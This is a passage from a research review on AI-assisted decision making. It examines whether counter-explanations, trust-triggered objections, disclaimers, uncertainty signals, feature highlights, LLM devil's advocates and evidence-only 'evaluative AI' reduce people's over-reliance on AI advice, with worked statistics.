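One likely explanation is that the objections were weaker when the advice was right. On the question about water, GPT-4o had to argue against the correct answer, strong polarity, but it wrote that polarity was the primary reason water dissolves salts and that low pH could help with certain salts. A reader could easily take this as confirmation of the advice. Someone told that the answer was low pH would presumably have read a much better objection, because GPT-4o could have cited polarity.

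The counter-explanations may have worked partly as a second opinion from a better adviser, because GPT-4o could probably answer most of the school science questions correctly, whereas the simulated advisers got 29% or 36% of them wrong. A hospital that used one model both to make diagnoses and to criticise them would not have that advantage. Srinivasan and Thomason's version with Llama-3.1-8B is closer to real use in this respect, because the same model produced the recommendation and the objection. But that version could show an objection only when the model's runs had disagreed, so any benefit could come from selecting those cases as well as from the timing of the objections.

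The high-trust results are also weaker evidence than a comparison of randomly assigned groups would be. The researchers assigned people to groups at random, but they defined high trust using ratings given after some people had already read counter-explanations and others had not. The main analysis pooled decisions, so a person who often gave ratings of 9 or 10 counted many times. When the researchers averaged by person instead, they found similar trends, but most high-trust and low-trust comparisons had fewer than ten people per group for over-reliance and fewer than five for total inappropriate reliance.

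Even if the gains are real, they apply to a small share of decisions. On the science questions, a person's first answer would differ from the calibrated adviser's about 43% of the time. If a quarter of those disagreements happened when trust was high, a gain of 8–20 points on them would raise overall accuracy by only one or two points.

### Objections that appear every time

Counter-explanations helped less when people saw one at every disagreement. With the overconfident adviser, highly trusting people who always saw them did worse than those who never saw them. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people examine objections less closely when they always see one. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) gives this some support. In that study, people relied more on AI help when they saw it less often, although this effect disappeared under time pressure.

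The result could also reflect who was left in the high-trust category. Someone who still gives a rating of 9 after reading objections at every disagreement may tend to ignore them. In the group that never saw objections, the high-trust category would also include people whose trust a few objections would have lowered.

Supporting explanations also worked better when the system showed them selectively. Showing them only when trust was below 5 reduced under-reliance by 13–31% and raised accuracy by 10–19%, but showing them at every disagreement lowered the doctors' accuracy. When the researchers combined the two methods in one session, people benefited from supporting explanations at low trust and from counter-explanations at high trust.

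### Reasons or delay

Reading a counter-explanation takes time, and that time alone may lead people to think again. Srinivasan and Thomason tested a pause without reasons on the science questions, using the calibrated adviser. When trust was high, participants saw the AI's answer and a request to consider it carefully, then had to wait 10 seconds before giving their final answer. This reduced over-reliance and improved accuracy. When trust was low, the system displayed a message that the AI was thinking and withheld its answer for 10 seconds, which did little to reduce total inappropriate reliance.

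Delay could account for some of the benefit of counter-explanations. Supporting explanations came with a 15-second wait before the final answer, to encourage people to read them. The paper mentions no such wait for counter-explanations, though they may have had one too. Even without a wait, a text of nearly 100 words takes about 25 seconds to read, longer than the forced pause.

An experiment to separate the two effects would need one group that reads a counter-explanation and another that waits equally long without one. *Who Thinks First?* (2026) uses this kind of comparison to test a different design. One group gets access to generative AI only after engaging with a task, while a second group waits for a similar time whatever they do. Srinivasan and Thomason did not match their pause in this way, and their request to think carefully was itself a mild warning.

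A pause can help people only if they already know enough to spot the mistake. Someone who has never heard of polarity will not learn about it during a ten-second pause, but might from a counter-explanation. Counter-explanations should therefore have the greatest advantage over pauses for the least knowledgeable users, although those users are also the least able to recognise a bad objection.

Cognitive forcing also fails in some settings. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 participants predicted violence by psychiatric patients. Three forms of cognitive forcing did not reduce the bias caused by AI recommendations, particularly among people who do not enjoy demanding mental work.

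### When high trust is justified

The advisers in these experiments were much less accurate than many real systems. They were less accurate still on the decisions that the researchers counted, because a user's disagreement is itself evidence that the AI is wrong. On a two-option question, if the user is right with probability *u* and the AI with probability *c*, and their errors are independent, the chance that the AI is right when they disagree is

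*c*(1 − *u*) / [*c*(1 − *u*) + (1 − *c*)*u*].

The table applies this to a layperson who is right 67% of the time. The errors were independent here because the program drew them at random.

| AI's chance of being right | Its chance of being right when the user disagrees |
|---|---|
| 55% | 38% |
| 65% | 48% |
| 75% | 60% |
| 85% | 74% |
| 95% | 90% |

For the calibrated adviser overall, the chance that the advice is right falls from 71% to about 55%. By the break-even rule, a counter-explanation then improves accuracy if it raises accuracy on wrong advice by more than 1.2 times as much as it lowers accuracy on right advice. With an adviser that is right 95% of the time, the gain would have to be more than nine times the loss, so a message that helped in this experiment could reduce accuracy with that adviser.

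The table also suggests that a better trigger could require both high user trust and low AI confidence. Trust indicates how likely the user is to accept a mistake, and confidence indicates how likely there is to be one. When the user already doubts the advice, an objection would be aimed at a wrong answer 62% of the time at an AI confidence of 55%, but only 10% of the time at 95%. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes systems that explain alternative answers when the AI's confidence falls below a threshold. Bansal and colleagues tested a similar approach, low-confidence highlights, which did not significantly improve accuracy. Srinivasan and Thomason propose criteria that take the AI's confidence into account, but their experiments used trust alone. An overconfident AI would limit the benefit, because it would display high confidence on many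 of its mistakes.

Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, gives another reason not to treat high trust as a fault. In her model, the right amount of trust depends on the AI's accuracy and on how much its evidence overlaps with the user's. If both rely on the same evidence, the AI's answer adds little. Users who overlook this count the evidence twice, and low trust can partly compensate.

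Ozdaglar applied the model to ChatBench, a collection of sessions in which people answered questions with help from a language model. People gave the AI's information only about a quarter of the weight it deserved. Correcting their trust would have raised accuracy by about 2.6 points with GPT-4o, but by almost nothing with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B. With a capable model, those users needed encouragement to accept its advice more often than reasons against it.

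### Estimating a user's trust

These experiments measured each user's trust by asking for a rating after every problem. Asking seems to have had little effect on behaviour. In a check on the science questions, people who gave ratings accepted 35% of the wrong advice they had initially disagreed with, compared with 37% for people who did not give ratings. But few professionals would want to rate their software after every decision. They also rarely learn straight away whether they were right, as participants did, and that feedback gave participants a clear reason to raise or lower their rating.

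Srinivasan and Thomason therefore tried to estimate trust from the record of each session. They developed the estimates on 45 sessions and tested them on 30 others. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged moments that were high-trust with the share of high-trust moments that the method flagged, and a perfect method would score 1.

| Basis for the estimate | Correlation with reported trust | F1 for high trust |
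|---|---|---|
| AI's accuracy on the last five problems | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| AI's accuracy minus the user's own so far | 0.25 | 0.38 |
| Running score of the AI's right and wrong answers | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| Running score weighted by the AI's confidence | 0.43 | 0.49 |
| Linear model of how trust changes | 0.51 | 0.39 |

The running score starts at zero. After each problem, the new score is *r* times the latest result (1 if the AI was right, −1 if it was wrong) plus (1 − *r*) times the old score. With *r* at 0.3, three right answers in a row bring the score to 0.66, and a mistake then cuts it to 0.16. The score captures the tendency to judge an adviser by its recent record, but people who see the same record can trust the adviser to very different degrees.

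An F1 score of 0.5 could mean that the method finds half of the high-trust moments and that half of the moments it flags are not high-trust. Half of the counter-explanations would then go to people with lower trust, who have less over-reliance to correct. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that a user's confidence, expertise and previous experience with AI may be better guides. But in their data, people who never used AI accepted 27% of wrong advice and weekly users accepted 30%, so experience alone would not help much.

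Chat histories are unlikely to solve the problem. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they record what users say next, but mostly not what users privately believe or later decide. A user who stops asking questions may be convinced, or may have given up on the answer.

### Testing reliance directly

Designers can also measure reliance without estimating trust. In *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025) used probe questions, for which they had the AI recommend a wrong answer. Participants had 20 minutes to treat as many fictional aliens as they could by solving logic puzzles. In the first experiment, with 147 people, responses to two probes predicted with 92% accuracy whether someone belonged to the more over-reliant half. Adding response times, general reliance on the AI and personality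 traits did not improve the prediction. The 92% figure may overstate the probes' accuracy, because the researchers measured over-reliance over the same ten minutes in which the probes appeared.

In the second experiment, with 526 people, the system used two probes to decide what support each person received. If someone seemed over-reliant, it hid the AI's suggestion whenever the AI was uncertain. Over-reliant people with this support scored 3 points higher than the AI alone, while over-reliant people who always saw the AI's suggestion first scored 3 points lower than the AI alone. Less over-reliant people did not benefit, and the overall improvement was not significant. The conditions were favourable because the simulated AI was uncertain exactly when its suggestion was wrong. The system could remove the bad advice for over-reliant people, which is easier than persuading them to reject it.

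Adapting the support also changed how people used it. Among less over-reliant people, those with personalised support accepted 41% of wrong suggestions, while those who saw a random mix of support throughout accepted 18%. Swaroop and colleagues think that people who saw the random mix learned to check the AI's suggestions, and that personalised support began too early for the others to form that habit. Counter-explanations that appear only at high trust could have a similar side effect if users come to treat their absence as a sign that the advice is safe.

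Probes would be hard to justify on real patients, but a hospital could include them in training cases or correct them immediately. Airport baggage screening already uses such tests to keep staff alert.

Other systems use results to learn which kind of support to offer. Bhatt and colleagues' *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* introduces Modiste, which starts with no information about the user. It uses a contextual bandit, an algorithm that tries the available forms of support and increasingly chooses whichever has worked best on similar cases. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Support in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues instead learn from data they have already collected. Their system chooses among options such as no help, a recommendation or an explanation, based on the user's knowledge, their enjoyment of thinking and the AI's uncertainty.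 In two experiments reported by Harvard SEAS, people whose support was optimised for accuracy made significantly more accurate decisions than people who were always given the answer.

Designers could add counter-explanations to the options in either system. The system would then learn when to show them, instead of using a fixed trust threshold. This would require many past decisions with known right answers, including enough cases in which the AI was wrong, and such cases are rare when the AI is highly accurate.

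## Experiments on general warnings and suspicious cues

For most of the messages in the last two sections, a person or a system had to find a reason against a particular recommendation. A general warning that the AI can err takes almost no work to produce. It is also always true, whereas an LLM that has to object to correct advice often makes something up. If general warnings protected people equally well, designers would have little use for counter-explanations.

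### Warnings before a simple medical task

In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, Vicente and Matute (2026) ran three experiments comparing people who received a warning with people who did not. Participants diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. The diagnosis depended on whether the picture had more dark or light cells. Participants classified 60 samples with recommendations from a simulated AI, then 25 more without them. The AI was wrong on 10 of the 60, always on the same kind of sample. In the first experiment, it misclassified every sample with 40% dark and 60% light cells but got the reverse mix right.

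The first experiment had 175 students. Before they started, some read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, some read that 80% were correct, and the rest read nothing about its accuracy. The other two experiments had 198 and 243 participants, recruited online, and used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The third also had a group that read the warning but worked without AI. The table shows the share of samples that each group misclassified. The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups.

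| Group (number of people) | Samples the AI got wrong | Reverse mix, which the AI got right | Same kind as first column, after the AI was off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" (64) | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" (52) | 20% | 6% | 13% |
| 1: No information (59) | 29% | 5% | 19% |
| 2: General warning (100) | 17% | 6% | 14% |
| 2: No warning (98) | 30% | 6% | 28% |
| 3: General warning (81) | 32% | 5% | 15% |
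| 3: No warning (84) | 35% | 3% | 24% |
| 3: General warning, no AI (78) | 4% | 13% | 6% |

In the first experiment, people who read that 20% of recommendations were wrong followed fewer than half as many wrong recommendations as people who read no warning. Their error rate on the 50 samples that the AI got right was only slightly higher, at about 1.6% compared with 1.0%. These results imply a break-even accuracy of roughly 96%, far above the 60% to 75% estimated for two-sided explanations.

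The task probably explains much of this. Anyone could check the recommendation in a second or two by looking at which colour was more common in the picture, so a warning only had to make people look. This fits the view of Vasconcelos and colleagues, who expect people to check advice when checking is easy. A doctor can't check a diagnosis of pneumonia so easily.

The first experiment is weaker evidence for emphasising errors over accuracy. Vicente and Matute recommend stating the error rate, but the two informed groups did not differ significantly from each other. Only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the uninformed group, and only in the second half of the AI-assisted samples. Vicente and Matute also cite Kim and Song, who found that people trusted an AI less and accepted less of its advice when they knew its accuracy, whichever way the researchers stated it. But an older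 study by Lacson and colleagues found that the wording mattered.

Participants' estimates suggest that any mention of accuracy makes people think about mistakes. The AI was wrong 16.7% of the time. People who had read "80% correct" later estimated that it had been wrong 35% of the time, and those who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%. People who had read nothing about accuracy gave the closest estimate, 22%, but followed more of the AI's wrong advice than either other group.

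The general warning worked in the second experiment but hardly at all in the third, where the difference between warned and unwarned people was not significant while the AI was on. Both experiments used the same warning, so the true effect may lie between the two results. Their average is a drop of about 8 percentage points in errors on the samples that the AI got wrong. People in the third experiment also saw messages about whether the AI was on or off, which may have drawn their attention away from the warning.

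If the 4% error rate of the group without AI is normal for these samples, the warning prevented about half of the extra errors caused by wrong advice in the second experiment and about a tenth in the third. Over all 60 samples in the third experiment, people with the AI misclassified about 6%, whether or not they were warned, while people without it misclassified about 3%. The AI was less accurate than the people it advised, so they would have made fewer errors by ignoring it.

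In the third experiment, 85% of warned people and 81% of unwarned people said they had noticed the AI making errors, and both groups estimated its error rate at about 20%. They knew roughly how often the AI failed, so lack of awareness was not the main problem, but they didn't use this knowledge on the samples where it failed. If a message had said that the AI tends to misjudge samples with nearly equal numbers of dark and light cells, they would have known which samples to check.

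Vicente and Matute mainly wanted to know whether people pick up an AI's bias and keep it after the AI is gone. In the second experiment, warned people repeated the AI's mistake about half as often as unwarned people in the unaided part. In the third, unwarned people made significantly more of these errors in the unaided part than people who had never had AI, but warned people did not. They conclude that the warning reduced the lasting bias, but the third experiment supports this only weakly because the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other in the unaided part.

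### Disclaimers in chat products

Chat products usually put a warning next to their answers instead of showing it once at the start. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested this kind of warning with 400 online participants. Each person answered two difficult law school admission questions and estimated the number of beans in two jars, first alone and then again after seeing advice written by GPT-4o. For one group, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify the information because the model might not know the full context.

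Bo and colleagues looked only at cases where the person's first answer differed from the advice. They divided the rate at which people switched to right advice by the rate at which they switched to wrong advice. They treated a higher ratio as a sign of more appropriate reliance, but caution alone can raise it. Someone who accepts 80% of right advice and 60% of wrong advice has a ratio of 1.33. If they become more sceptical and accept 60% and 40%, the ratio rises to 1.5, although both acceptance rates have fallen by 20 percentage points.

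On the law school questions, the disclaimer significantly raised this ratio. People who saw it switched to wrong advice less often and to right advice more often than people who didn't, so caution can't be the whole explanation. Those who saw it may have read the arguments more carefully. But the result comes from two questions and about 100 people per group, and the disclaimer did not significantly change final accuracy.

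In the bean-jar task, the same disclaimer made people move less towards the AI's estimate without making them better at choosing when to move, which is consistent with general caution. A person can reread a legal argument to look for a flaw, but looking at a jar again doesn't reveal the number of beans. The difference between the two tasks therefore fits the idea that a reminder to check helps only when people can check, though with so few questions it could also be due to chance.

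Yao's (2026) Leiden master's thesis, *How XAI Explanation Formats Influence Human Judgment in AI-Assisted Misinformation Evaluation*, found a similar trade-off with a different reminder. Participants judged short news items with an AI's help. When the AI was wrong, about 61% of final answers matched its answer, whether people saw only its verdict or also the words that had influenced it. When people saw a "boundary cue" along with those words, they agreed less often with wrong advice and possibly with right advice too, though the statistical evidence for either change was limited.

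### When every answer carries a warning

If every answer carries a disclaimer and the AI is right 95% of the time, 19 out of 20 checks will find nothing wrong. If each check takes a minute, users spend an average of 20 minutes for every error that could be found. At 99% accuracy, this rises to 100 minutes. Users who stop checking may have learned that it is rarely worth the effort, and users will learn this faster as models improve.

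In hospitals, this problem is called alarm fatigue, in which staff who receive many false alarms learn to ignore them. Bo and colleagues expect something similar with chat disclaimers and suggest they work best for new or occasional users. Their experiment couldn't test this because each person saw the disclaimer only four times. *The Transparency Trap* (2026), a survey experiment on disclaimers in financial and medical settings, also leaves habituation to future research. It found disclaimers ineffective even among its 52 mostly young, highly educated respondents, but relied on their own ratings of trust and didn't measure whether they had read the disclaimer.

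The tissue experiments give a little evidence about how long a warning's effect lasts, because participants read the warning once and then worked through 60 samples. In the first experiment, people who knew the error rate stayed about equally cautious throughout the AI-assisted part, while uninformed people followed more wrong advice in the second half than in the first. In the third experiment, wrong answers became more common in the second half even among people who had read the warning. Whole sessions lasted about 13 minutes, so if the warning's effect faded, it did so within minutes. Any such fading was not habituation in the strict sense, because participants saw only one warning.

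A more selective warning can do better, as the correct prescribing alerts did in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues. Bo and colleagues suggest showing disclaimers only where error rates are particularly high, which would make their appearance informative. But even specific messages can help less when overused, as counter-explanations did when Srinivasan and Thomason showed them at every disagreement.

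Warnings can also do harm when the system is better than they imply. Vicente and Matute cite a 2024 study by Gaba and colleagues in which people were less likely to trust a fair model if it came with an explicit warning about bias. The warning affected their trust more than what they could see of the model's performance. A company that puts the same disclaimer on a weak model and a strong one may therefore lead users of the strong one to rely on it too little.

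### Doubt expressed in words

An LLM that expresses doubt about only some of its answers gives users more information than a fixed disclaimer does, if those answers are wrong more often than the rest. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) cites experiments in which people relied less on an AI that sounded less confident, and in which reliable expressions of uncertainty improved their accuracy. Reliability matters because people may respond to the AI's tone whether or not it matches the facts.

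In *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) tested confidence signals with 5,151 American adults who regularly used generative AI. Each person saw one chatbot answer about caring for a snake plant, calculating an acceleration or taking a blood-pressure drug. About 4,100 of them also saw a signal of high or low confidence, shown as a label, a percentage, a speech bubble or a sentence in the answer itself. For example, the low-confidence sentence for the plant said that few sources listed the same instructions and told the user to double-check.

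On a five-point scale, people rated answers about 0.15 points less accurate when the signal was low than when it was high. The drop was about the same for right and wrong answers, and the type of signal made no significant difference. The researchers assigned the signals regardless of whether the answer was right, so people could not use them to spot errors. In a real product, the same reaction would help if low confidence usually came with wrong answers, but only slightly, because the effect was small.

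People had trouble recognising the errors. The wrong answers included a starting dose five times too high, yet people rated wrong answers only about 0.15 points lower on average than right ones. Most would have needed the specific fact, such as the correct dose, to see the problem. The experiment measured opinions about a chatbot and did not require anyone to act on its answers, so the effects on real decisions could be larger or smaller.

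Warren and colleagues also interviewed eight AI users, who disagreed about what a confidence figure means. Some took it as the probability that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the AI had verified the answer, so she wouldn't need to. If a system expresses doubt about a few answers, users like her could skip checking the others.

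*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) reports a large experiment that varied where an LLM's uncertainty was shown. Marking the uncertainty of individual words or word fragments made people agree with the AI more overall and did not help them detect errors. Perhaps the unmarked text looked safer by comparison. Showing uncertainty about the relations in an answer did not increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and did fewer web searches. They also reported relying more on the AI, including on its information about uncertainty. They seem to have relied on the display instead of checking the answer themselves.

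Bo and colleagues also tested word-level marking, highlighting words to which GPT-4o had assigned a low probability when it wrote them. On the law school questions, people followed wrong advice less often with highlights than without. They also tended to follow right advice less often, but that change was not significant. In the other experiment, highlighting raised agreement instead. Neither experiment showed that highlighting made people better at telling right advice from wrong.

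One problem with highlighting low-probability words is that they do not always mark doubtful claims. A model may split the probability between "large" and "big" in a sentence that is certainly true, and it may assign a high probability to a false number. Bo and colleagues did not tell participants how they had chosen the highlighted words, so a reader who sees "however" in red has reason to feel uneasy but does not know what to check.

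### Explanations that expose a suspect feature

A cue can also be specific, easy to understand and still unrelated to whether the advice is wrong. Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2022), in *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, asked 600 online participants to read 14 short biographies and decide whether each person was a professor or a teacher. An AI recommended an answer for each and made six errors, all of which followed gender stereotypes. It labelled three female professors as teachers and three male teachers as professors.

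One group saw only the recommendations. The other two also saw highlights on the words that had most influenced the AI, which the researchers identified with LIME. The researchers had trained one model to use words related to the job, such as "research" and "students", and another to use words that predict gender, such as "she" and "husband". They chose biographies on which the two models agreed, so every participant received the same advice and only the apparent reasons differed.

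People who saw gendered words rated the AI's fairness at 2.5 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.5 for people who saw job-related words. Gallaga's *When Should Humans Override AI?* reports that they also overrode its recommendations more often, by 4.5 percentage points. But they were right on 58.0% of the biographies, compared with 56.9% for people who saw job-related words and 59.5% for people who saw no explanation. These differences in accuracy could easily be due to chance.

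In the published figures, gendered highlights led to about 4.5 more overrides per 100 biographies than job-related highlights did. Accuracy was one percentage point higher, which implies that roughly 2.8 of the extra overrides corrected an error and 1.7 replaced a right answer with a wrong one. That net gain is well within the margin of error. The gendered highlights look worse when compared with no explanation, because people who saw them overrode significantly more right recommendations.

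Participants' opinions of the AI followed the same pattern. Those who thought it least fair overrode 52% of its recommendations, compared with 31% for those who thought it fairest. In the group shown gendered highlights, participants who rated the AI as less fair overrode more of its recommendations, and the increase was about the same for correct and incorrect ones. The highlights seem to have lowered people's opinion of the whole system without helping them identify which recommendations to reject.

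The gendered model used gendered words in both its right and wrong answers, so a highlighted gendered word was little evidence that a particular answer was wrong. Gender also can't have been the only source of the errors, because the model that used job-related words made the same six mistakes. A user who successfully ignored everything the gendered model had inferred from "she" could still have been misled by "students".

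The suspicious highlights did change how the errors were distributed between women and men. Without explanations, participants mistook 41.3% of the women professors for teachers but only 21.9% of the men professors. With gendered highlights, the gap halved, from 19.3 percentage points to 9.7. People more often overrode the AI when it called a woman a teacher, whether or not she was one. They mistook fewer women professors for teachers, but more men professors. An employer might value the more equal error rates even without any gain in accuracy, but they don't show that the reviewers had learned to catch the AI's mistakes.

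A designer could make the cue more informative by testing whether the suspect feature affected the recommendation. The system could replace "she" with "he", change the other gendered words to match, and run the model again. If it warned users only when the recommendation changed, they would know which recommendations depended on gender. They would still have to read the biography to find out whether the woman was a professor.

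## Experiments in which the AI plays devil's advocate or gives no recommendation

A large language model can respond to what users say, unlike a fixed warning or written objection, and some researchers have used this ability to add an artificial devil's advocate to group discussions. Others have removed the recommendation and shown users only the evidence about each option.

### A devil's advocate in group discussions

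Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, built on their earlier finding that groups over-rely on AI more than individuals do. Their 350 online participants formed 120 groups and predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years. Groups started with three members, but some lost one during the study. Each group considered eight real defendants, described by details such as age, race, criminal record and latest charge. For each defendant, members made their own predictions, saw the prediction of an AI called RiskComp and discussed the case in a chat window. They then predicted again, and the majority's answer became the group's decision.

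The researchers deliberately gave RiskComp a blind spot by training it on data that excluded all Black defendants with fewer than ten earlier adult offences. RiskComp was right in 66% of test cases overall but in only 48% of those involving these defendants. Participants had no chance to discover this, because their practice cases included no such defendants and RiskComp got 75% of the practice cases right. Two of each group's eight real cases came from the blind spot. In the cases chosen for the experiment, RiskComp was right on 37.5% of the blind-spot cases and 62.5% of the others, so on average only about 56% of its advice was right.

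GPT-3.5 played the devil's advocate in four versions. Two argued against RiskComp's prediction, and two argued against whatever most members had predicted at first. In each pair, the static version posted three short criticisms at the start of the discussion, while the interactive version could reply throughout. The interactive version replied only when someone offered an analysis that supported the prediction it was arguing against, so it did not challenge people who already doubted that prediction.

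| Devil's advocate | Groups | Clearest difference from groups without one |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | – |
| Static, against the AI | 28 | Followed right advice more often (*p* = 0.062) |
| Interactive, against the AI | 28 | More accurate decisions (*p* = 0.047) |
| Static, against the majority | 23 | None significant |
| Interactive, against the majority | 17 | None significant |

Only the interactive version that argued against the AI made a statistically significant difference. Groups with this version scored 0.135 standard deviations higher on accuracy than groups without a devil's advocate (95% confidence interval 0.002 to 0.269). Each decision is either right or wrong, so a standard deviation is at most 50 percentage points, and the gain was at most about 7 points, or roughly one more correct decision for every two groups. The researchers compared four versions with the control groups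 on three outcomes, and one *p*-value of 0.047 could easily arise by chance among 12 comparisons.

If the gain is real, general scepticism can't explain it, because RiskComp was right slightly more than half the time. But the experiment doesn't show where the improvement came from. No version significantly changed how often groups followed wrong advice. If the static version that argued against the AI had any effect, it made groups follow right advice more often (by 0.200 standard deviations), which is odd for an objection. Perhaps its criticisms were weak enough to reassure people, and some of GPT-4o's objections to correct science answers could have had the same effect.

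The gain from the interactive version came mainly on ordinary cases, not in RiskComp's blind spot, where groups most needed help. GPT-3.5 was given RiskComp's predictions but no information about its training data. In one group, the static version produced the right question, whether RiskComp was biased against Black defendants, but the members had no information to answer it with. Chiang and colleagues suggest giving the devil's advocate details of the training data, which would turn a general suspicion into a reason to doubt particular predictions.

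Members of groups with the interactive devil's advocate that argued against the AI also wrote about 198 more words per group than members of control groups. The longer discussion might have improved their decisions regardless of what the objections said. To separate the two effects, researchers would need a comparison group that receives neutral prompts to keep talking.

These groups performed best but rated their own performance lowest, at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 4.42 for groups with the static version against the AI. They also rated their teammates' information as less useful than control groups did (3.82 compared with 4.41). A team that chose its software by how well meetings seemed to go might well drop the only version that helped. Chiang and colleagues suspect that constant argument made the discussion uncomfortable. Some irritation was justified, because GPT-3.5's comments were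 repetitive and prompted people to consider facts that the defendants' profiles didn't contain.

The versions that argued against the majority may have failed because GPT-3.5, like people assigned to play devil's advocate, was less persuasive than a sincere dissenter. A simpler explanation is that these versions argued against RiskComp's prediction when most members accepted it and for the prediction when most rejected it, so the effects on reliance could cancel out.

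### Dissent in groups with unequal power

Members of those groups were anonymous equals, but in many workplaces the person with doubts also has the least power. *Conversational Agents as Catalysts for Critical Thinking* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) created this situation in 12 groups of four, each with three "seniors" and one "junior" whose bonus supposedly depended on the seniors' opinion. In one task each group chose which employee to promote, and in the other it chose a contractor. The instructions steered the seniors towards a safe option and the junior towards a riskier one. In one of the two tasks, GPT-4o posted a gentle counterargument to the majority view about every eight messages.

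With the counterarguments, juniors' satisfaction with the outcome rose from 4.08 to 4.96 out of 7. Among all members, satisfaction with the process rose from 5.10 to 5.55. People's sense that they could safely disagree did not change significantly.

*Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) reports on 24 groups that did the same tasks. In half of them, the AI worked as before. These are probably the same 12 groups, because both papers report the same average score (4.08) and standard deviation (2.15) for the juniors' psychological safety with the AI. If so, the 2026 results for counterarguments don't independently confirm the earlier ones.

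In the other 12 groups, the junior could also send the AI a private message, which it rephrased and posted as its own. This was meant to protect juniors by hiding the source of the dissent, but they felt less safe (3.17, compared with 4.25 without AI) and rated the overall experience lower (2.92, compared with 3.79). Juniors watched the group dismiss their ideas as a machine's opinion. "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it", one senior said. The private channel also gave juniors more to think about, since they had to decide what to tell the AI and then wait for its turn.

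The counterarguments improved the atmosphere much more than they affected decisions. Across the 2026 experiment, about 80% of final decisions followed the seniors' preferences. The tasks had no right answer, so even a large shift towards the junior's option would not have shown that decisions had improved. The AI also made no recommendation, so these experiments concern conformity to other people rather than over-reliance on AI. Together with the experiment on reoffending, they suggest that people's satisfaction is a poor measure of how well a devil's advocate works. In the reoffending experiment, the version that may have improved accuracy made people feel worse about their work, while Lee and colleagues found that people felt better even though decisions hardly changed.

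### Arguing against the user's first answer

A devil's advocate can also challenge an individual's own opinion. *Beyond Recommender* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 140 people who sorted 20 short news items into business, entertainment and politics. Participants answered, received help from an AI and answered again. In a pilot study, people answered correctly about 80% of the time. Some participants had an AI that was 90% accurate and others had one that was 65% accurate, and they could see their AI's accuracy on the screen.

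The AI played one of three roles. As a recommender, it named a category and highlighted words for and against it. As an analyser, it marked the two most likely categories and highlighted words for and against each category, without recommending one. As a devil's advocate, it highlighted only words that counted against the person's first answer and pointed to an alternative. It did this even when that first answer matched the underlying model's prediction.

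With the 90% accurate AI, people were most accurate when it acted as a recommender. With the 65% accurate AI, they were most accurate when it acted as an analyser, although only the difference from the devil's advocate was statistically significant. The analyser and the devil's advocate both reduced over-reliance on the weaker AI compared with the recommender. But the devil's advocate increased under-reliance, and people were reluctant to keep using it at either level of accuracy.

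The figures for over-reliance on the better AI are not very reliable. That AI was 90% accurate, so it was wrong on only two of the 20 items, and each of the six groups had only about 23 people. Ma and colleagues also counted any wrong final answer on those two items as over-reliance. Because there were three categories to choose from, this included people who rejected the AI's wrong answer but chose another wrong one.

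The devil's advocate was poorly targeted because it objected to every first answer. If people are right 80% of the time, then in every 20 cases it argues against about 16 right answers and four wrong ones. By the break-even rule, it improves accuracy overall only if the gain in accuracy on wrong first answers is more than four times the loss on right ones. A better design would object only when the model disagreed with the person. If the model's mistakes and the person's were independent, about 70% of those objections would be to wrong answers with the better AI, and about 37% with the weaker one, instead of 20%.

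Ma and colleagues suggest that the AI recommend an answer when its confidence is high, and analyse the options without recommending one when its confidence is low. This would work less well with an overconfident AI, as would counter-explanations triggered by low confidence.

### Miller's proposal to give evidence and no recommendation

The analyser resembles a proposal in Miller's *Explainable AI Is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), which asks readers to imagine two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and why, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are planning, then gives you evidence for and against it. Prudence does the same for any alternative you raise but hardly ever offers an opinion. At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster. Miller thinks most explainable AI works like Bluster, because it recommends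 an answer and then defends it.

Contrastive explanations in the older sense don't solve this problem, because they also support the recommendation. Miller's alternative, evaluative AI, gives evidence for and against any option the user wants to consider. It can narrow down the options but does not have to choose one.

Miller illustrates this with a tool for diagnosing skin lesions. The tool puts the three most likely of seven possible diagnoses in bold. When the doctor selects basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer, the tool lists the lesion's location, colour, scarring and occasional bleeding as evidence for it, and the asymmetric shape, itchiness and recent change of colour as evidence against it. The doctor can then select melanoma and compare the evidence on the two diagnoses.

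Miller argues that recommendations limit people's control, because people can accept or reject a recommendation but get no help in exploring an idea of their own. Miller also argues that evaluative AI fits how experts think. According to research by the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues, experts use intuition to arrive at a few likely explanations and then look for evidence to test each one. Miller expects a recommendation to disrupt this process by fixing people's attention on one option.

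Miller also cites Rudolph's 2003 study of trainee anaesthetists. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about every option did not do much better. The trainees who made the best decisions jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it. This is a good reason to show people evidence against the option they favour. It is a weaker reason to hide the AI's recommendation, because a system can recommend an option and give the evidence against it, as a counter-explanation does.

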